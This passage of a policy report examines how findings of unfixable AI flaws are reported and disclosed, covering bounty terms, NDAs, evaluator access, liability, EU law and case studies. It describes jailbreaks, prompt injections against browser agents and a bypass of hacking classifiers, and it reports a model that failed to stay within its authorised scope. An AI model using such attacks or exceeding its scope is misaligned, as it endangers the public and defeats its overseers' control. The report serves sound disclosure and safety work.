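Some ordinary programme rules make this worse. An older version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded problems that the company already knew about. This makes sense for a bug the company will soon fix, since it avoids paying twice. But if nobody can fix a flaw, the company could reject later reports of it as duplicates indefinitely, including one that shows the flaw to be far more dangerous than anyone thought. Three of the companies most welcoming to AI reports also ask researchers to propose a mitigation, according to Piao and colleagues. An evaluator with a non-actionable finding may have none to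 propose.

The companies have a reasonable argument for limiting rewards. One general weakness can allow countless jailbreaks, and a company that paid for every one would repeatedly pay to learn about the same weakness. But a company could still read reports that it declines to pay for.

Google told researchers that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", SecurityWeek reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google wants people to report such issues through the product itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this in 2026. They could click a thumbs-down button and label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", but they received no acknowledgement. They could also fill in a legal form, which warned that Google might take no action. Neither method let them describe how a jailbreak worked, only what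 the model had said in one case. Google can therefore learn about individual instances of a flaw this way, but will have trouble learning about the wider class.

Other companies may send no substantive reply. xAI, now SpaceXAI, excludes model problems from its bounty programme and directs people to a safety mailbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that mailbox a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case and the account is his own, but he used the route the company prescribes.

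Whether a fix exists usually doesn't decide whether a company accepts a report. Most of the policies that mention prompt injection accept reports of it, although nobody knows how to remove that weakness from current models. Companies seem to care more about whether the attack violates an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer from seeing another's data. Policies that describe AI flaws in those terms put them in scope 91 percent of the time. Dark Reading's *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* lists earlier Google rules that make the same distinction. Google accepted an injection that changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it, but not a jailbreak that produced bad content in the user's own session.

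According to press reports, Google's newer programme excludes prompt injections, but Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. The press reports may refer only to injections that affect content.

The flaw in the email assistant should therefore qualify for the reporting channels at many companies that have them, because it lets a stranger read private correspondence. It is less clear where to report the weapons jailbreak, because the only person in the conversation is the one who wants the answer, and the victims are members of the public with no account to break into.

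### Twelve reporting systems

An evaluator can also report to someone other than the developer. Before building their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems run by developers, security coordinators and organisations that collect AI incidents. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report. Only three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's programme, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content has none of these features.

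These figures describe what the systems offer, which may differ from practice. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The survey's entry for Anthropic may also be out of date, because by May 2026 the company had closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme and moved reports to its bug bounty.

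Sharing a finding matters a great deal when no fix exists, because another developer may have found a partial remedy or may be about to release a product with the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use this agreement, since outsiders can't tell.

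Many of the researchers that Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that these systems existed or which ones applied to their findings. The forms range from 7 fields in one of OpenAI's to 53 in one from MITRE, a US research organisation. A researcher whose finding affects several developers may have to fill in several forms.

Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to decide which reports to handle first. It is even more useful to know when a flaw has no fix, because the researcher and the company have no repair date to agree on, so the publication date may be the main thing left to negotiate.

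### Bounties that require secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks. Both run private programmes for universal jailbreaks that get biological information past a model's safeguards, and both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has a programme, with quite different terms, for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

| Programme | Who can submit | Top reward | What the finder may publish | Source and date |
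|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $35,000 | No jailbreak, even a resolved one, without Anthropic's consent | Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), March |
| OpenAI, biological | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 | Nothing the NDA covers | OpenAI (2026), July |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone, without an NDA | None | The finding, once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August |

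The April 2026 terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and turned the single-model bounty into an ongoing programme. Companies often revise such terms. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes across 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, so a researcher should check the current version before signing.

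The agreements cover much more than the text of a biological jailbreak, which there are good reasons to keep secret. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they may not tell anyone outside it that they found a jailbreak. They therefore can't publish even an existence notice without permission. The restriction doesn't bind Anthropic, which reserves the right to indefinitely store, share and publish whatever participants submit.

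Unlike an ordinary embargo, the secrecy in Anthropic's biological programme doesn't end when the flaw is fixed or after an agreed period. If the company fixes the flaw, the participant loses little except credit for finding it. If it can't, the agreement may keep the participant from ever telling the public, other developers or governments about it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements, under which researchers would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They could also tell governments at any time and report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. The time limit is essential for flaws without a fix, because researchers would otherwise never be free to describe their work.

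Anthropic's cyber programme comes closer to this. Its participants may report a jailbreak to other vendors, and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. But if Anthropic insisted on waiting for a fix, participants would face the same problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. The timing fits, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government shut down Fable 5. But the difference may also be because biological threats are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, which is a legitimate reason to be more careful with biological findings. That justifies keeping the method secret, but not concealing whether the safeguards failed.

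Strict agreements may also reduce the number of reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on Hacker News, an online forum, who had relevant interests but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". They add that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media instead. If so, an agreement meant to keep jailbreaks secret may lead some researchers to publish them in full. Both have a professional interest in the matter. They quote the terms accurately, but nobody has measured how many researchers the terms deter.

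### What invited evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company by agreement see much more than bounty participants do and have so far been able to publish more. Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public reporting: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the evidence.

METR, the evaluation organisation that worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, published detailed reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context, and the report doesn't mark every omission.

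METR and Redwood Research carried out their investigation at OpenAI under terms that were formally more restrictive. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. It evidently allowed a good deal to be published, since the report describes the methods, the evidence, the limits on access and how much the redactions matter. But OpenAI could have removed nearly all the findings, so readers of such a report have to trust the developer not to remove too much, as well as trust the evaluator to be honest.

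Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed narrower limits for the evaluators he has promised to admit. The company could remove information that is legally privileged, sensitive for security or commercial reasons, or shared by a third party in confidence, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

This would be a clear improvement, but it leaves a gap for flaws without a fix. Details of a flaw remain security-sensitive for as long as it stays open, so a company could remove them from every report for years without breaking the rule. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control over the report's conclusions and state whether any redaction affects them. With both measures in place, the redacted report would still serve as an existence notice.

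Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings while the evaluator still disclosed the purpose and dates of the assessment. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to give evaluators access, but the company would be most tempted to use it when the evaluator had found a serious problem that the company couldn't fix. Readers of a report that gave only the purpose and dates might guess that this had happened, but they couldn't tell what kind of danger it was or which products had it.

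### Telling a government

A developer that doesn't want to warn the public could still warn a government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind's stated aim of telling authorities about an unmitigated and material risk. Of the developer commitments described here, this is the closest to a policy for non-actionable findings, because it applies when mitigation has failed.

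It is also a weak commitment. The company decides whether a risk is material, and it could argue that a filter which stops some attacks has already mitigated the risk. An aim also doesn't bind the company to do anything. Such language is common in the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that the study assessed. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word. The study scored the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the median score was 18 percent. A low score doesn't prove that a company would stay silent, since the study assessed written commitments and a company may do more than it promises.

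Evaluators could also go to the authorities directly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the agreement with the developer should name a government body to receive the most serious unresolved concerns, in a report with few redactions. Before going to that body, the evaluator would normally try a senior safety official at the company, and then its board. METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for cases where the company declined to fix something. Anthropic did fix one bug within a day of hearing about it, so the question may not have come up. When no fix is available, the most important decision is often whether to restrict or withdraw the model, and usually only senior people can make it.

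Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that giving evaluators a route to report findings to the government could make developers less willing to grant them access. They expect such a route to be difficult to establish while their assessments remain voluntary for developers.

### When a record could reach a court

Some companies may prefer not to receive a report. If a developer writes down that its model has a dangerous flaw and someone is later harmed, the victim's lawyers could use the record to show that the developer knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this fear may explain why some companies leave reports of jailbreaks unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that creating such a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

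The incentive is probably stronger when no fix exists. A company that repairs a flaw can look responsible by showing a court the report and the date of the repair, but if it can't repair the flaw, the report is evidence that it knew about the danger and kept selling the product. It could point to any restrictions it added, but if it decided against restrictions because of their cost, that decision may be on record too.

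Some evidence suggests that developers worry about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, then retreated from that position after public criticism. This doesn't show that any company ignored a report for legal reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recognise that understaffed or disorganised safety teams would also leave emails unanswered.

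The same fear can limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues note that once a company has shared incident reports, board minutes or unredacted findings, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. They recommend that the developer and the evaluator agree in advance how to respond. For instance, the evaluator could promise to tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive details confidential.

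Such terms deal with documents that become public through a court, but don't remove the risk that the documents will count against the company. Ignoring reports doesn't remove that risk either, because the researcher has a record of what they sent and when, and an automated reply is at least some evidence that it arrived.

### Losing access

Evaluators have their own reasons to keep quiet. An independent researcher who probes a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and the developer could close the account or threaten legal action. Invited evaluators have more to lose, because a developer that dislikes their report can choose not to invite them again. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. Outsiders can't easily check for this because they don't see the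 first drafts.

An evaluator may have a respectable motive for staying silent. Suppose an evaluator that published one unfixable flaw would lose access to the next five models, each with flaws the developer could repair. Silence might then protect more people than publication. But a developer could use the same reasoning to suppress every unwelcome finding, and users would come to trust an evaluator whose reports left out the worst results.

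The usual protection for independent researchers is a safe harbour, a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and within agreed limits. Some proposals would also protect researchers from losing their accounts. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18 percent of those that don't. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the protection may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer it. On the platform HackerOne, for example, the last record of the programme that Anthropic closed marked the field for a general safe harbour as true but left a separate field for an AI safe harbour empty. The empty field wouldn't reassure a cautious researcher, although it doesn't mean that Anthropic would have sued anyone.

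A safe harbour can't make a developer invite an evaluator back. Charnock and colleagues address that problem with terms that both sides accept before the work begins. If the developer has already agreed that the evaluator will publish detailed reports every quarter, an unfavourable report isn't a breach of trust. They also want access to be continuous, because a developer that arranges each assessment separately can invite evaluators when it expects good results, whereas ending a permanent arrangement would be conspicuous.

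Other terms would make evaluators less dependent on the developer. Evaluators would declare conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on what they find. They might also have to wait before taking a job at a company they had assessed, as bank examiners do in the United States. Charnock and colleagues admit that few people have the necessary skills and that a long waiting period could discourage them from becoming evaluators.

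Developers can still refuse all of this while assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues therefore want agreements to preserve any legal right individual evaluators have to report serious dangers to the authorities. If a company blocked an evaluator's findings, the evaluator could still tell a regulator about an unfixed flaw.

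## What happened when findings without a fix were disclosed?

Telling the authorities about a flaw can have drastic results. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release because of a reported jailbreak. Most disclosures of flaws that nobody could fully fix have had less drastic results. One example is a 2020 notice addressed to no particular company.

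### A notice about a whole class of classifiers

On March 19, 2020, CERT/CC warned in vulnerability note VU#425163 that attackers can use adversarial examples to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent if they can influence its input. Gradient descent adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors, and developers use it to train nearly every neural network that sorts inputs into categories. The note was therefore much broader than most CERT/CC notes, which usually concern flaws in particular products.

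In the formal version, a trained network gives an input x a label, and the attacker finds a second input that differs from x by less than some amount ε but gets a different label. This definition is too loose for a vendor to use in testing a product. If the attacker may choose x, almost any classifier counts as vulnerable, because the label has to change somewhere and two inputs on either side of that point can be nearly identical. If x is fixed, there is usually some ε too small for the attack to work. CERT/CC's examples are clearer. Attackers had made speech recognition transcribe words of their choice and made facial recognition identify the wrong person. Researchers had also made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes on a closed road course.

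CERT/CC wrote in its note that it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution". It recommended training models on examples of attacks, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee protection, and adding ordinary security measures around the model. It also warned that two other kinds of proposed defence fail against an attacker who knows about them. This warning may have been the most useful part of the note, since a company relying on one of those defences learned that it needed something else.

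CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note did not describe a flaw in any specific product. It would also have had trouble identifying the affected vendors, since vendors seldom disclose which algorithms they use. Secrecy would have achieved little, because academic researchers had been publishing such attacks for years.

The note's practical effect is hard to find. CERT/CC left the severity fields blank, which produced a score of 0, so a security team that sorted notes by severity would have read this one last. Three of its four authors also contributed to the paper by Spring and colleagues, which considers what would happen if such flaws received CVE numbers. US federal civilian agencies effectively have to patch only vulnerabilities in a national database, which accepts only those with a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools rely on the same numbers. As a result, much routine security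 work misses flaws without a CVE number.

Assigning a CVE number would also have created difficulties. When a communications protocol cannot be used securely, the rules allow a single CVE number for the protocol itself, which makes clear that its designer or standards body has to fix it. Nobody has that responsibility for gradient descent. An agency required to patch every known vulnerability could comply only by retiring the classifier, which Spring and colleagues count as a fix. Five years after the note, Sinha and colleagues still saw little progress towards robust classifiers.

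### Jailbreaks that carried over between models

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, showed that jailbreaks developed on openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots, including OpenAI's and Google's. Nobody knew how to stop such jailbreaks in general. The researchers told the affected companies before publication, then released the full method and code without waiting for a general fix.

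They argued that publication would add little harm for the time being, because any dedicated team could have discovered the method and people were already sharing other jailbreaks. In terms of the earlier calculation, they thought attackers were nearly as likely to have a working jailbreak without the paper as with it. This argument was reasonable in 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could do much less damage. It would be a weaker defence of publishing a jailbreak for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

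The companies blocked the examples in the paper but not the general weakness. In 2023 developers relied heavily on training models to refuse, and defences have since become more elaborate. Anthropic, for example, now also runs classifiers that check requests and answers, monitors for misuse, and keeps some customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Other researchers have used the 2023 method as a standard test of new defences, so publishing it probably helped those researchers, though nobody can say how much sooner the defences arrived as a result.

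The class of flaw is still open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Toxins that passed DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft. They found that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software often failed to recognise them. They didn't make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been toxic.

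The researchers started in 2023 and privately told the makers of the screening software about the problem. Together they developed a partial patch. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to keep their harmful function. The published paper describes the problem, the patch and what the patch still misses, but the researchers put the sensitive data under managed access, so anyone who wants it has to apply.

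As with Spectre, disclosure could wait for a partial remedy. It also helped that few organisations write or run the software, so a private warning could reach most of the people able to act, whereas CERT/CC had no such list of organisations for its classifiers.

### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Within days, social media users were posting prompt injections that worked against the browser's agent, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, publicly discussed the risk and described the company's defences, including systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. Attackers would have learned little from him that they couldn't have found on social media.

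A longer notice followed on November 7. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls the problem unsolved and gives examples of what an attack could do, such as share a user's bank statements with a stranger. It also says the company had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers". OpenAI repeated its usual advice to limit the agent's access and give it narrow tasks. It also told users to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's. It compared this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car.

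Following this advice takes the attention that an agent is supposed to save users. But OpenAI had built part of the advice into the product by making the agent pause on sensitive sites if the user switches to another tab. A control like this is more likely to work than a general warning.

OpenAI published its demonstration of the false resignation letter in December, after updating every user's copy of the agent to mitigate that instance of the flaw. It promised to share "what we can" about later work, which lets the company choose which findings to disclose.

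OpenAI later introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stronger restrictions for people at higher risk, and "Elevated Risk" labels for some features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) dates the announcement to February 13, almost four months after Atlas launched. Users who didn't know they were at risk would have had little reason to turn on Lockdown Mode.

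In January 2026 the security company Zenity reported further flaws in Atlas to OpenAI. It presented them at the Black Hat conference on August 5, along with flaws in AI browsing tools from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, for a total of more than 20 flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*. Attackers could have used them to download private files, take over a password manager or shop on the victim's account. Zenity found that Atlas had the most protections of any tool it tested, but still took control of it. OpenAI said it had deployed an update earlier in the year.

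Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, argued in 2025 that reporting every prompt injection privately achieves nothing, yet his company gave OpenAI about seven months between the report and the talk. The two may be consistent, because he had accepted private reports about how an agent is built, and several of Zenity's findings concerned what the browsers allowed their agents to reach. Perplexity's browser, for instance, could read and write files on the user's computer, and Perplexity has since fixed the flaw that let Zenity exploit this.

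Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 bounty, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. The other companies left some flaws open, saying that they couldn't reproduce them, had seen them before or didn't think they were worth fixing. Google hasn't solved prompt injection, but its response suggests that at least some of those flaws were fixable.

OpenAI had scheduled Atlas for retirement on August 9, four days after the talk. The company didn't publicly blame prompt injection, and it kept similar browsing features in its ChatGPT app, so the retirement is weak evidence that disclosure led OpenAI to withdraw the product.

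### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable was released to the public with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests.

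Researchers at Amazon found a way past those classifiers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government attributed the finding to a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon. *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (Tech Times, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Treasury Secretary himself. Few people who find a jailbreak have that kind of access to the government. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

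On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without any details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

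Anthropic argued that the finding was far too minor to justify a recall because the jailbreak was narrow, the vulnerabilities the model had found were simple and already known, and other public models could find them too. It wrote that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. That is probably right if the standard requires a model to have no jailbreaks, since no developer has built such a model.

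Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company over the next few weeks. The June 12 statement mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, shutting down Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers, who could have used another model.

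Most of the public evidence on severity comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. It reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Even if Anthropic was right, the government had some reason for caution on June 12. A bypass that reaches minor capabilities might lead to one that reaches dangerous ones, and officials had had very little time to find out whether this one would.

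Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, the Commerce Secretary reserved the right, in a letter, to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included telling the government about malicious activity.

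Anthropic had a partial fix for the reported jailbreak in under three weeks. The broader class of jailbreaks remains unsolved, and Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

### A scale for the next jailbreak

Neither the government nor Anthropic had an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the last. Whoever applies the scale may raise the level afterwards but not lower it.

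One ground for raising it is that no mitigation will be available soon. Some bounty programmes do the opposite and exclude such flaws.

But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero and is not scored further. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would presumably have scored zero. Existing tools also improve, so an unfixed flaw could drop to zero merely because competitors' models had caught up. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. This would have counted as serious that month but would score zero now.

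This is a reasonable measure of the risk that one model adds, but a poor measure of the total risk if every leading model has the same weakness, because each developer could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk.

Publishing a jailbreak also raises its score, because attackers can then obtain it easily. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for this factor. This is reasonable because the scale measures current danger, but a developer could use it to argue against any disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the project but object to developers grading their own flaws. In Gleave's experience of testing models before release, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to act.

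### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI disclosed in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that one of the model's safeguards was weakened at release. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

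OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing how to fix it, but the press report gave other developers little help if their unreleased models had similar problems.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What testers found | Mitigation available | Who heard first | Detail published | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2020 | Attackers can force wrong answers | Partial | The public | General description | No fix for the class |
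| Transferable jailbreaks, 2023 | One jailbreak can work on many models | None for the class | Developers | Full method and code | Developers blocked the examples |
| DNA screening, 2025 | Redesigned toxins pass | Partial patch | Makers of screening software | Results, with sensitive data under managed access | Patched software still misses some designs |
| Atlas, 2025–26 | Strangers can take over the agent | Partial | The public, soon after launch | Effects and advice from OpenAI; working examples from users | Updates and optional restrictions |
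| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | A bypass of the hacking safeguards | Suspension, then a new classifier | US government | General description | Access returned after 19 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | A weakened safeguard | Unclear | The public, at release | General statement | Release went ahead |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Model exceeds its authorised scope | Withholding the model | OpenAI's own staff | Brief press report | OpenAI shelved the release |

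Nobody appears to have publicly traced a serious attack to any of these disclosures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks and that Russian cybercriminals have used them, but they don't connect either group to a particular publication. Attackers have no reason to reveal where they found a method, so a connection could easily exist without anyone else knowing.

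The clearest harm came from the response to a disclosure. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable and Mythos when both went offline, and the security teams that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop that work for at least two weeks. Evaluators who expect an official to overreact may hesitate to report anything, though a government that heard about every serious jailbreak would presumably get better at judging them.

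In most of the cases, some mitigation or restriction followed the finding, but publication was responsible for little of this. The DNA-screening companies developed their patch while the finding was still private. Zou and colleagues warned developers about the jailbreaks before making them public, and OpenAI updated Atlas before publishing its demonstration. The prospect of publication may have made some companies work faster, but we can't tell from these cases. CERT/CC's notice, the only one that reached no company privately, had the least visible effect. But it concerned the broadest weakness, so private warnings might not have achieved more.

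Seven cases are far too few to estimate how often disclosure does harm. Even if the first five were a random sample and none had led to an attack, the true rate could be as high as about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The sample is also far from random, because people choose which findings to publish. Suppose evaluators make 100 findings, of which 20 would cause serious harm if published. If they publish half of the other 80 and only one of the dangerous ones, outsiders see 41 disclosures, 40 of them harmless. Disclosure would look very safe to them because the evaluators had withheld 19 of the 20 dangerous findings.

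Suppressing findings also hides the harm that secrecy causes. If a company kept a flaw secret and attackers found it anyway, the victims might never learn that somebody could have warned them. Non-disclosure agreements keep some findings out of the public record, and others never become public because a company doesn't reply to the report. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI is public only because he wrote about it himself.

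Even the Fable case might never have become public if Amazon's researchers had told only Anthropic and Anthropic had quietly added its new classifier. Users would probably have noticed only that the model refused more of their coding requests.

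## What does the law require?

Anthropic probably would have broken no law if it had blocked the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found and told no one. Many laws require companies to disclose risks in AI products, but most of these duties begin when a company sells a product, when attackers exploit a flaw, or when somebody gets hurt, rather than when someone discovers the flaw.

The table lists the main duties. In the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. A high-risk system is one that faces strict rules because of its use, for example in hiring, policing or medical devices. A general-purpose model is one that other companies can build into many products.

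| Rule | Who must tell | Recipient | What starts the duty | Waits for a fix? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Sale | No | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Learning of an unacceptable risk | No | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | Serious incident | No | In practice, the same dates |
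| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Release | No | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU's AI Office | Serious incident | No | August 2, 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Authorities and users | Exploitation by attackers | Only the final report | September 11, 2026 |
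| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Public; state | New model; critical incident | No | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Public; state | New model; critical incident | No | January 1, 2027 |
| US securities law | Listed company | Investors | Material risk | No | Already in force |
| US product liability | Seller | Buyers and users | Known danger | No | Already in force, but varies by state |

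### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's amended AI Act covers risk management in Article 9, instructions for deployers in Article 13 and incidents in Article 73. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible and add controls for those it can't eliminate. The remaining risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgment first, and the article sets no numerical limit. If the provider can't honestly call the remaining risk acceptable, disclosing it isn't enough, and the provider shouldn't sell the system.

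Article 9 covers only risks that the provider could reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by supplying adequate technical information. On a strict reading, this excludes risks that nobody can do anything about. But because information counts as a remedy, Article 9 still covers a danger the provider can't fix if a deployer could avoid it once informed.

Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to the risks covered by Article 9. A provider could therefore argue that the instructions needn't mention a risk that Article 9 excludes because nothing can be done about it. But Article 13 separately requires the instructions to state how accurate, robust and secure the system proved in testing, and any known circumstances that could change this, with no exception for risks that lack a remedy. A provider that knew hidden text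 could take over its system would struggle to justify leaving this out.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A flawed system that is on the market by then may therefore never need the new instructions.

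The email assistant probably isn't high-risk. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk only if it falls within one of eight listed areas or is part of certain regulated products, and ordinary office software meets neither condition. Article 53 is more relevant. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets out how developers can meet this duty. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, and many free open-source models are exempt.

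Article 53 probably requires the developer to warn the mail service about prompt injection, but it doesn't require the mail service to pass the warning on to the doctor, let alone the doctor's patients.

### Findings and incidents

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes one purpose of these reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify important risks. But an incident is serious only once it has led to a harm such as death, serious damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so Article 73 doesn't require providers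 to report the results of a test that caused no such harm.

The Omnibus left the date for Article 73 unchanged. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, so reporting under it will probably start then too. Under the amended Act, a company that makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it will usually report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models.

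Article 20 fits an evaluator's finding better. A provider that learns its high-risk system "presents a risk" must investigate immediately and inform the authorities, even if the system hasn't harmed anyone. The phrase comes from EU product law, where it means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. A provider that has already judged its residual risk acceptable under Article 9 will be reluctant to admit that a new finding meets this definition.

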